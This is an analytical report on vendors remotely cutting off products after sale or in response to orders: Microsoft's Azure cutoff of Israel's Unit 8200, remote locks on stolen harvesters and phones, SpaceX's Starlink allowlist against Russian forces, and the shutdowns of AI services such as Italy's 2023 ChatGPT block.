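When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western software companies withdrew from the Russian market. They were responding to the war and sanctions, not to evidence that particular customers had misused their products. The withdrawal is still useful here because the same companies cut off both customers who had installed programs on their own machines and those who used cloud services.

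In March 2022 Microsoft, Adobe, Autodesk and SAP stopped new sales in Russia, and Oracle suspended its operations there. SAP, a German company whose programs run the accounts, stock and payrolls of many large firms, announced in April that it would stop supporting programs installed in Russia. Customers of its Russian cloud that were not under sanctions could have their data deleted, take it back or move it to a foreign data center for the rest of their contracts.

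Installed SAP systems kept working after SAP left Russia, but their owners lost fixes, legal and tax updates, and access to the vendor's engineers, which matter more over time. Russian firms could hire local specialists to replace some of this support. Cloud customers had less choice because the vendor could end the service on a fixed date. In December 2023, the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and Russian companies, with a transition period until March 20, 2024. Shortly before that date, Microsoft notified Russian organizations that it would suspend dozens of cloud products, including the data-analysis service Power BI. These organizations had weeks to export their data, while companies with old copies of Microsoft Office could keep using them.

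There is less evidence about what customers did next. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in mid-2022 that searches for pirated Microsoft software had risen by as much as 250% after the company suspended sales. This shows interest in unlicensed copies, but one person may search several times, and some people who search never install anything. Companies that run unlicensed software have reason not to report it, and the vendors that left lost much of their ability to observe the market.

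The Russian government also encouraged replacement. In 2022 it legalized parallel imports, which are genuine goods imported without the brand owner's permission. This helped buyers get computers and network equipment, but it couldn't restore a cloud account that the vendor had closed. The same year, President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure from January 2025. Domestic suppliers such as 1C, which makes accounting software, and Astra, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, had a chance to take over customers. The deadline was almost three years away, which suggests that the government expected foreign programs to keep running for some time.

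### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft partly cut off Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, from its cloud platform, Azure. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure in 2022. Intelligence sources said that the unit's own computers could not hold an entire population's calls.

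On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, exposed the project, reporting that the system could collect, replay and analyze millions of calls a day. Later Guardian reporting, carried in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but The Decoder notes that it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

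Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the military used Azure to compile mass-surveillance data. In May, Microsoft announced that an internal review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people. The review addressed a narrower question than whether the military was storing civilians' calls, and it did not lead to a cutoff.

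On August 15 Microsoft (2025) opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its terms of service prohibit this type of storage. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) explains that the company does not read customers' content in such investigations, so the investigators relied on financial records, internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

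A cloud provider doesn't necessarily detect more misuse than the seller of an installed program. It controls the computers and can see how much storage a customer uses, but if it promises not to look at the content, a huge archive of intercepted calls may look like any other large archive. The surveillance project had run for about three years before Microsoft acted.

On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It had told Israeli officials late the week before, about six weeks after the Guardian's first article.

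The unit had probably moved the archive by then. The Guardian's sources said that it took the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication, and planned to put it on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that military officials claimed the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. In AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

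Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company disabled the subscriptions and that its factual findings had not changed. It cites only press reports from the time for the move to a competitor. Microsoft has not publicly identified the unit, and the review could not directly confirm what the files contained because nobody opened them. The best evidence that they held civilians' phone calls comes from the journalists' sources and leaked documents.

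The cutoff was also narrow. The defense ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI services, including language translation, from Microsoft. AP reported that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit from moving the surveillance to one of them. Hossam Nasr, an organizer of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid and one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees fired or arrested after protests, called the move a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that most of the contract remained.

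A later court case casts some doubt on the claim that Israel lost nothing. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had collected 50 recordings from his phone lines and given six to the FBI. The Shin Bet said in a document submitted to the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services where they were stored. The defense asked the court to stop the authentication of the six copies, and the outlet knew of no ruling.

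If the filing is accurate, at least some recordings had no accessible backup, or the Shin Bet could not reach the backup that Unit 8200 had made. Either way, the cutoff would have blocked access to evidence in a criminal trial, a harm Microsoft probably did not intend. This account comes from one news outlet's description of court papers, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own statements about what it disabled.

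### Reputation, cost and precedent

Critics argue that revocations mostly protect the vendor's reputation. Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* calls one of NSO's reports "more like a sales brochure". In January 2024, NSO's American lawyers also gave its 2023 report to a contact at the US House of Representatives on the company's behalf. The timing of other cutoffs fits the critics' view. Hacking Team accepted Ethiopia's explanation after the first exposure and suspended the country after the second, and Microsoft acted under pressure from employees and investors.

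A customer that is cut off to protect the vendor's reputation still loses the product, but the chance of a cutoff then depends on publicity as well as on the harm done. A vendor with this motive will tend to ignore abuse that nobody has reported, and may restore a customer once attention fades, as Hacking Team was preparing to do. NSO gave up revenue, which suggests that it was at least willing to pay for its reputation, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it cut off its worst customers.

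Publicity can also warn the customer. Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its archive, while Microsoft took about six weeks to investigate and decide. Freezing the data on the day of the first report could have prevented the move, but a provider that did this routinely would sometimes freeze the data of customers who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service.

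There is some support for the view that revocation burdens the customer. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* cites analysts who expected that switching to another provider would take time and technical effort and might briefly make intelligence analysis less efficient, but was unlikely to paralyze the unit. Storage is fairly easy to replace, but the unit also used Azure's computing power and AI tools to process the calls, and rebuilding that on another platform is probably more work than copying files. Nobody has published a measure of how much capability the unit lost or for how long.

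Revocations might also change what other companies do. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed Microsoft's decision as a strong signal to other companies, and Israeli reporters described it as the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel. The clearest test was whether competitors would follow. The digital-rights group EFF urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much, but reported that neither had given a substantive answer to its earlier questions about their work with Israel, and that Amazon had not acknowledged its request. If Amazon did accept the data, Microsoft's example did not deter it.

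Microsoft changed some of its own practices. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures*, reported that its inquiry had examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military. Several staff who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were its reservists. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers left in 2026, though the company's summary of the inquiry does not mention them. Microsoft now plans stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive projects, and a review of how it manages employees' foreign security clearances. It has also opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. These steps could help Microsoft detect misuse without anyone reading customers' files, but it has not yet published results.

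Berger also argues that companies can limit state surveillance when courts and internal watchdogs defer to security agencies, but that agencies may respond to cutoffs by avoiding private clouds, especially foreign ones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had already called for Israel to become more self-sufficient in its security industries, and Israel Hayom argued that Microsoft's move strengthened his case.

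## Tractors, phones and satellite terminals disabled after sale

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200's storage because the files were on Microsoft's own computers. Makers of tractors, phones and satellite dishes hand over the whole device, so a remote lock has to work on something the wrong person may already have. The evidence on such locks ranges from one story about stolen harvesters to ten months of reports from a war.

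### The Melitopol harvesters

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealer. DW, relaying a CNN report, put their value at nearly $5 million and the price of a single combine harvester at $300,000. The thieves hauled the machines about 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where onboard GPS units tracked them to the regional capital, Grozny, and a nearby village. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had remotely activated the anti-theft devices.

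It is not clear who sent the command, which could have come from the dealer or the manufacturer. The Swedish company Väderstad, whose equipment was also looted from a Ukrainian dealer, wrote on Facebook that "the machines" had been locked remotely, but that does not identify who locked the John Deere harvesters.

Detection, often the hardest step, was easy here because a dealer notices when machines are missing and has a record of each one. The cutoff also took effect across a front line, in territory where Ukrainian courts and police could not reach the thieves. But the dealer did not get the machines back, and the lock did not deter the theft, perhaps because the soldiers didn't know about it.

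DW's account ends with the machines standing idle in Chechnya, a few weeks after the theft. Some experts thought hackers could get them running again. That is plausible, since some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions. The thieves could also sell the machines for parts. Engines, tires and hydraulic pumps make up much of a harvester's price, and most of them would probably work in another machine even if the harvester stayed disabled.

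This account comes from one unnamed source in an occupied city, relayed by two news organizations. It is decent evidence that a lock can work at long range, but it provides almost no evidence of how often locks work. Remote locking also worries honest owners, and critics point out that a maker who can stop a stolen tractor could stop any tractor for any reason. John Deere's license bars farmers and independent mechanics from modifying the software, and the company faces several lawsuits over repairs.

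### Phone locks

Phones should provide better evidence than harvesters, because people steal so many of them. In 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone, which links the phone to the owner's account on Apple's servers when the owner signs in. A thief can erase the phone but can't set it up again without the owner's password, because the phone has to contact those servers first. Makers of Android phones later added similar locks. Minnesota and California then passed laws requiring anti-theft functions on new smartphones from July 2015.

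Officials in New York, San Francisco and London who campaigned for the locks reported that iPhone thefts fell in the months after Apple introduced its lock, while thefts rose for Samsung phones, most of which did not yet have one. This comparison is more informative than counting iPhone thefts before and after the lock, because a general fall in street crime should reduce thefts of both brands.

The comparison can still exaggerate the benefit. If the lock leads thieves to take 10 Samsung phones instead of 10 iPhones, the gap in thefts between the two brands widens by 20, but people lose as many phones as before. Total thefts matter more, but a fall in them could have other causes. The laws are even harder to evaluate, because Apple's lock was already in use and a manufacturer has little reason to make a separate phone for two states.

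Phone theft has continued despite the locks. London's police have traced many stolen phones abroad, and in 2025 they announced that they had broken up a network suspected of sending tens of thousands to China. A locked phone still contains a screen, a camera and a battery that a repair shop can use. Mobile operators can also block a stolen handset by its identification number, but a block in Britain does little if the phone ends up in a country whose operators don't enforce it. British police and members of Parliament have therefore pressed Apple and Google to cut off stolen phones from their online services worldwide. Apple has objected that criminals could get an innocent person's phone blocked by filing false reports.

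### How Russian units got Starlink

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. A user needs a subscription and a terminal, a flat dish small enough to carry. The first terminals reached Ukraine on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) puts the number there at around 200,000 by the fall of 2025. Ukrainian units use the terminals to talk to headquarters, watch live video from drones and direct artillery. One artilleryman said his unit could open fire within three to five minutes of spotting a target when it had a live feed.

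SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops had it too. Nordsint, a research group that tracks the trade through customs and product-safety paperwork, found that Russian sellers imported terminals through third countries and activated them with accounts registered abroad, often in Europe. Large Russian shopping sites sold them openly. One retailer, with over 271,000 subscribers on Telegram, advertised direct shipments from Dubai and Hong Kong. In May 2024 a freight company in the United Arab Emirates sent a shipment of terminals to Kyrgyzstan, supposedly for lakeside tourist lodges. Nordsint matched the shipment to photographs on a Telegram channel that sold Starlink for military use. The freight company said it had followed the rules and only handled the transport.

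Aid may have been another source. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) delivered 5,175 terminals to Ukraine's government, most of them donated by SpaceX, and a Ukrainian agency handed them out without tracking them. An audit by USAID's inspector general later found that nearly half were in Russian-occupied areas, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Nearly half of USAID Starlink terminals sent to Ukraine*. The public part of the audit gives no direct evidence that Russian forces used them, and some may have been in towns that Russia captured after the terminals arrived.

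SpaceX could see every terminal on its network but could not easily tell which army was using one. A foreign account was weak evidence that a terminal was Russian, because only about half of the terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) explains that Ukraine needed a list of approved terminals partly to protect its own soldiers' unofficially activated ones. Location was not much more reliable. Near the front, the two armies' positions are often intermingled, and Ukrainian drones fly over occupied land, so blocking every terminal beyond the front line would have cut off both sides. Russian forces were reported to be using Starlink by 2024 and kept using it for about two more years.

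### From a speed limit to an allowlist

The problem became urgent in late 2025, when Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 kilometers. *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the war from published footage and statements, reports that a satellite link let a drone fly beyond its usual radio range, resist jamming and send live video to its operator, who could then steer it into a moving truck. In January 2026 Russian drones struck vehicles on a main supply road up to 100 kilometers behind the front. That month Russian forces also used the link on the BM-35, a larger drone, reportedly extending its range from 200 to 500 kilometers.

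On January 27, drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. According to The Insider's *No connection*, this attack was the formal pretext for action, although Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, thought the drones might have used a different radio system.

SpaceX started with a speed limit, which required no information about who was using a terminal. By January 31, terminals lost their connection when they moved faster than about 90 kilometers per hour. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives a range of 75 to 90, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. The limit did not affect terminals in trenches and command posts or stop slower aircraft, and many Russian reconnaissance drones fly at 40 to 60 kilometers per hour.

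On February 2 Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced an allowlist under which only registered terminals would keep working in Ukraine. Soldiers registered through DELTA, the military's battlefield software, while civilians and companies used public service centers or the government's online portal. On February 5 Fedorov said that the first registered terminals were running and that Russian terminals were blocked. Russian troops reported mass outages the same day.

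An allowlist avoids the detection problem that limits most cutoffs. SpaceX no longer had to find each Russian terminal, because every terminal not on the list lost service. Legitimate users also lost service if they had not registered or if the list was out of date. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that some unregistered military terminals had gone offline, and Fedorov asked people whose terminals did not work yet to wait, since officials updated the list once a day. Beskrestnov said that Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered in time, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine has not published a count of these wrongful cutoffs. With around 200,000 terminals in the country, a 1% error rate would have disconnected 2,000 legitimate users, some of them in combat.

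### Effects on drones and command

The clearest effect was on long-range drone strikes. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, had regularly published videos of attacks deep behind Ukrainian lines. The Insider found no such videos after the start of February, and the Institute for the Study of War noticed that the unit stopped giving locations for its strikes from February 4. Rubikon might have become more secretive for other reasons, but Ukrainian soldiers in the Dnipropetrovsk region separately reported that the Molniya drones attacking their supply routes had disappeared. Losing the link would explain this, because an operator cannot steer a drone at that distance without one.

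The block did not stop Russian air attacks in general. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russia launched fewer small attack drones but more glide bombs in the Zaporizhzhia region. Larger drones kept flying with mesh networks, in which each aircraft relays the signal to the next. Fiber-optic drones, which trail a cable, never needed Starlink.

Most of the evidence on command and communications comes from interested parties. Beskrestnov spoke of a "disaster" for the Russians, and Ukraine's strategic communications center said the command of Russian units was experiencing serious interruptions. But Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defense minister, said losing the terminals had not affected the work of drone units, and another general said only individual units had used them, mainly to mislead the Ukrainians.

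Russian pro-war bloggers are more useful witnesses, because they want Russia to win and had no reason to flatter Ukraine. They described command posts without video and troops forced to return to the methods of 2022 or early 2023. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) quotes one blogger who wrote that the front "isn't collapsing, but it's destabilizing". Some bloggers also use such complaints to attack the ministry, so they may have exaggerated. Kolomychenko similarly expected slower communication and worse coordination of mobile groups, but "not the collapse of command systems", since Russian troops still had military radios and cables behind the front.

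### Effects on assaults and territory

Claims that the block stopped Russian assaults need more caution. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8, a drop of at least 40%. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so February 1 was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The drop also began on February 2, three days before the mass outages. The speed limit was already in force by then, but it affected drones in flight, not the terminals that infantry commanders used.

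Ukraine retook over 200 square kilometers between February 11 and 15, its largest gain in more than two and a half years, according to an Agence France-Presse calculation based on Institute for the Study of War data and published by RNZ (2026). Other estimates for February range from 49 square kilometers, for two sectors of the front, to 300, which Ukrainian media attributed to military sources. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the recaptured land as contested, not liberated.

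A later report by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who reports to Congress on US support for Ukraine, put the recaptured territory at about 400 square kilometers for January to March. It cites the Defense Intelligence Agency and the US military's European command, which judged that the loss of thousands of terminals left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded". But it also rates Russia's command and control over the whole quarter as almost certainly more effective than Ukraine's. Both judgments can be right if the disruption was sharp but mostly confined to a few weeks and to the units nearest the front.

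Data on Russia's rate of advance cover a longer period. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026) and Semafor's *Russia's battlefield progress stalls entirely* (2026) use figures from the Institute for the Study of War, which this section converts to square kilometers.

| Month | Land taken by Russia |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 600 |
| January 2026 | about 320 |
| February 2026 | about 120 |
| March 2026 | no gain |

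Russia's advance had already slowed by almost half before SpaceX acted, which is a good reason not to credit the block with the entire decline. A comparison with the previous year gives stronger evidence that the block had an effect. Russia took an average of 9.8 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026. In January 2026, the rate was still about 10 a day, so practically all of the shortfall against 2025 arose after January. Spring mud does not explain the shortfall, because it slows vehicles every year and the comparison covers the same months.

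Several things changed in February. Ukraine moved large forces to the southern front and attacked. On February 10 Russia's internet regulator began to slow down Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage. The authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, so its effect on the front may have been small, but soldiers also used Starlink to reach Telegram, and losing both made each loss worse. The institute lists the counteroffensives, the Starlink block and the Telegram restrictions as possible causes without estimating how much each contributed. Ukrainian commanders may also have timed their attack to exploit the Starlink outage, in which case the effects of the two cannot be separated.

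### Attempts to get back onto the network

Russian forces first tried to get their terminals onto the list. Some paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. Ukraine's agency for prisoners of war said that Russians had also blackmailed the families of captured soldiers into registering terminals, and Ukraine's security service detained people it accused of taking part. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. If that is accurate, those registrations covered only a small share of the thousands of terminals Russian forces had used.

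The attempts also exposed the people making them. A Ukrainian hacker group, the 256 Cyber Assault Division, used fake registration services on Telegram to collect the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in payments, and to identify 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russian forces. Ukraine's defense ministry confirmed the operation. Russian channels then warned soldiers about such services, which probably also made soldiers less likely to trust genuine offers.

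Registered terminals were still at risk of being disabled. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Kitachayev that SpaceX could see when a terminal registered in Ukraine was operating on the Russian side of the front. SpaceX could therefore check a terminal's location as well as whether it was on the list. The location check is likely to be weakest within a few kilometers of the front, where infantry most need a connection.

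### Substitutes for Starlink

The obvious replacement was Yamal, a satellite service from a subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom. Its geostationary satellites orbit far above Starlink's, so signals take longer to travel. According to Euromaidan Press' *"It's ass": Ukraine's intelligence intercepts Russian troops struggling with Gazprom terminals*, the system has only five satellites, and civilian customers inside Russia take up most of their capacity. Soldiers complained that the dish lost its signal in wind or snow, that 50 gigabytes cost 6,000 rubles, and that they needed the internet to look up the connection settings. The dishes are also large, and a Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that they often gave away the position of company and battalion command posts.

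UNN's *Russian troops are looking for alternatives to Starlink at the front* reported that other units chained Wi-Fi antennas together to carry a connection forward from the rear. It also reported tests of mobile-phone networks and another satellite system. Ukrainian drones attacked the antennas and the people installing them. Some soldiers went back to wired field telephones, and others bought civilian Chinese radios that need relays beyond 10 to 15 kilometers. All of these substitutes restored some communication, mostly for headquarters and fixed positions. Assault groups and drone crews close to the front had the fewest options.

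Estimates of how long Russia would need varied. Stupak thought in March that Ukraine had a window of about three months, possibly longer. A Ukrainian drone commander gave about six months, and the Institute for the Study of War expected at least six months before Russia could recreate even some of the strikes that Starlink had made possible.

The main long-term substitute for Starlink is Rassvet, a Russian satellite network that is also in low orbit. Russia launched 32 Rassvet satellites in March and July 2026, while Starlink has more than 10,000, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Росія вже використовує аналог Starlink для військових операцій в Україні* (2026). In November, Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).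 In early December, it cited satellite equipment found inside a Molniya drone as evidence. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* adds that Russia may also have taken over 36 satellites that it effectively seized from the British company OneWeb in 2022, but that the scale of military use is unclear. A third batch of Rassvet satellites reached orbit the same week in December (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

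Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in stressing the threat because it wants partners to pay for countermeasures. Gutterman writes in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* that troubled satellites and a lack of ground terminals could leave Russia waiting for years. Satellites in low orbit move quickly across the sky, so a few dozen can cover any one place only part of the time. After ten months, Russia had perhaps recovered an occasional satellite link for some drones, but it had not rebuilt a service that any infantry unit could switch on in a field.

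### The same control turned on Ukraine

In October 2026 a remote restriction affected Ukraine's own forces. Their long-range drones depended on Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. On October 14 drones using Starshield began to lose their connections above certain speeds. Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public footage, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than its average for the previous month. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Kuragina describes crews testing how fast they could fly before the link failed.

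The 71% figure covers a single day and counts only filmed strikes, so a broken video link could reduce recorded hits more than actual hits. Still, the fall was immediate and large, and no seasonal change or new offensive explains it as well as several factors explain Russia's losses in February.

Ukraine regained full use of Starlink on October 24, when the new defense minister, Yevhenii Khmara, reported stable connections at more than 400 kilometers per hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). Less than three weeks later the limits returned, and Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that they were disrupting the drones that intercept Russian attacks. President Volodymyr Zelensky described a maximum of 161 kilometers per hour over occupied territory, but SpaceX said nothing had changed.

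By late November, Zelensky said Starlink service was normal over Ukrainian-held land but still limited over occupied areas. This meant Ukrainian interceptors could not chase jet-powered Russian drones until the drones had crossed the front, which was often too late. In an interview relayed by Хартия'97's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026), he said of his attempts to find out who had decided to limit the service, "It's like ping-pong." President Trump denied giving the order, Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, and the secretaries of state and defense denied any involvement.

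The allowlist did not protect Ukraine, an authorized user, from this harm. It keeps the seller from mistaking a customer for an intruder, but the seller, or a government with influence over the seller, can still restrict approved customers later. Musk reportedly ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive in the Kherson region, and in 2023 SpaceX said that it was restricting the use of Starlink for controlling attack drones. Replacing the service is as slow for a friendly customer as for a hostile one. Kuragina judges that an independent satellite network would take Ukraine years to build, and that the realistic alternative is a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones.

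### Connection, lists and leftover value

The three products differ in ways that help explain how well their locks worked.

| Product | When it needs a connection | How the seller knows the rightful users | What a disabled unit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machine | To receive the lock command | Dealer's stock records | Parts of a machine costing up to $300,000 |
| Phone | To be set up again after someone erases it | Account that the owner signs in to | Screen, camera, battery and other parts |
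| Starlink terminal | All the time it is in use | Government registry | Little to a soldier at the front |

A harvester can cut wheat with no signal, so a remote lock works only if the command arrives before the thief takes the machine out of range. A Starlink terminal is useless without its connection, so SpaceX could disable the Russian terminals by having its satellites stop serving them, without sending a command or relying on any mechanism inside the terminals. A phone falls between the two. It can do a great deal offline, but once erased it must be authorized again before it can be used, and the lock blocks that step. Designers of location checks for AI chips face the same choice between a device that runs until it receives a command to stop and one that stops unless it keeps receiving authorization.

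The allowlist was possible because one government could check the users in one country and had an urgent reason to do so. Ukraine already had DELTA and a national online portal, and a soldier who failed to register would notice within a day that the terminal had stopped working. SpaceX could not easily do the same for all its customers, because no authority could vouch for every ship, farm and household that uses Starlink, and many legitimate owners would never hear that they had to register. Phone makers avoid this problem by having each owner create the record at the first sign-in, though that record shows only who set the phone up, not whether that person obtained it honestly.

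The value of a disabled device matters mainly when people steal for money. A thief who gets a fraction of a phone's price for its parts may still find the theft worthwhile, and a harvester stripped for parts in Chechnya could keep others running, as Iran kept some F-14s flying by stripping the rest. Russian units, by contrast, had bought their satellite terminals to use them, and one Russian channel posted a video of soldiers eating lunch off a disabled one.

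## When a whole AI service was switched off

SpaceX could cut off Russian terminals in Ukraine because a government had given it a list of everyone else's. Twice, an AI company without such a list has responded to an order by switching off a service for every user the order could apply to. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI closed ChatGPT, its chatbot, to people in Italy for four weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for customers everywhere, and most customers lost access for 19 days. Both shutdowns are natural experiments, meaning events that researchers did not arrange but can study almost as if they had. Nobody counted scams, malware or other abuse before, during and after either shutdown, so there is no direct measure of the effect on misuse. The shutdowns do provide evidence about how quickly people look for a way around a shutdown and who is harmed by it.

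### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, and OpenAI disabled access for people in the country. The authority objected to OpenAI's conduct, not its customers'. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection and storage of personal data to train the model, and it opened an investigation under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The authority lifted the block on April 28 after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

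The block covered one product. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, note that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology. They also list two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, as available. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this, dating Bard's launch in the European Union to July 2023 and Claude's launch in Europe to May 2024. The dates are more convincing, so most Italians probably had no official general-purpose chatbot to switch to.

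They could get around the block with a well-known tool, a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country so that a website cannot see where the user is. Guides for Italian programmers appeared online within days.

### Searches for a way around

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected daily figures on Google searches about VPNs in 25 EU countries to see how many people looked for one. Searches rise and fall for many reasons, including the approach of Easter, so comparing Italy before and after the block would have been misleading. The researchers needed to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block.

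The synthetic-control method uses data from other countries to estimate what Italy's searches would have been without the block. In the version used here, a statistical model first identifies the shared influences that moved searches up and down across the other countries. It then uses the three weeks before the block to estimate how strongly Italy responded to each influence, and projects Italy's searches forward. The estimated effect is the real figure minus the projection. If the projection for a given day were 30 and the real figure 80, the estimated effect would be 50.

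On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the block, VPN searches in Italy were 52.2 percentage points above the projection. They averaged 20.6 points above it over the whole working week. The points are measured on the Google Trends scale, which sets the busiest day in the chosen period at 100, and are not shares of all Italian searches. Google Trends publishes no raw counts. The excess fell steeply after Monday, averaging about 13 points over the other four days.

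The researchers think people stopped searching because they had found what they needed. But some may have read about VPNs in the news, looked them up and lost interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky concede that searches might show only intent, and they could not get daily data on VPN use itself. Bonabi and colleagues add that searches returned to their earlier level after the block ended. This links the rise to ChatGPT but doesn't show how many people regained access.

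Data on Tor measure behavior more directly because they count users. Tor is a free network that hides a person's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. Some relays, called bridges, are left out of the public directory, which makes them harder for websites to recognize and block. The number of Italians using ordinary relays barely changed, but the number using bridges was about 10% above the projection for the week. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The pattern is consistent with ChatGPT refusing connections from known relays, but Tor has few users in any country, and some of the new bridge users may have had other reasons for using it.

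### How quickly developers' work recovered

If people got around the block quickly, their work should have recovered quickly too. Both research teams tested this using GitHub, a website that stores programmers' code and records the date of each change.

In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, Italians were about 50% less likely to publish a release, a finished version that others can install, on the first two working days. Over the next three working days, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, so the 50% difference was small in absolute terms. The paper's other measures of activity did not fall significantly.

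Their 2024 paper replaces the earlier finding that output recovered within two working days. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and uses broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on what Italians produced in the first four working days. The main exception was that Italians closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests). Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. The paper's suggested explanation is that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave novices wrong answers they could not detect.

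Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italian users' total output fell 6.4% during the four-week block, then returned to its earlier level. Output fell 15.2% among the least experienced quarter, the opposite of what the 2024 paper found for novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky, though, recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, for four days, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did over four weeks. In the Bonabi study, output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth, and only the first and last drops were statistically significant.

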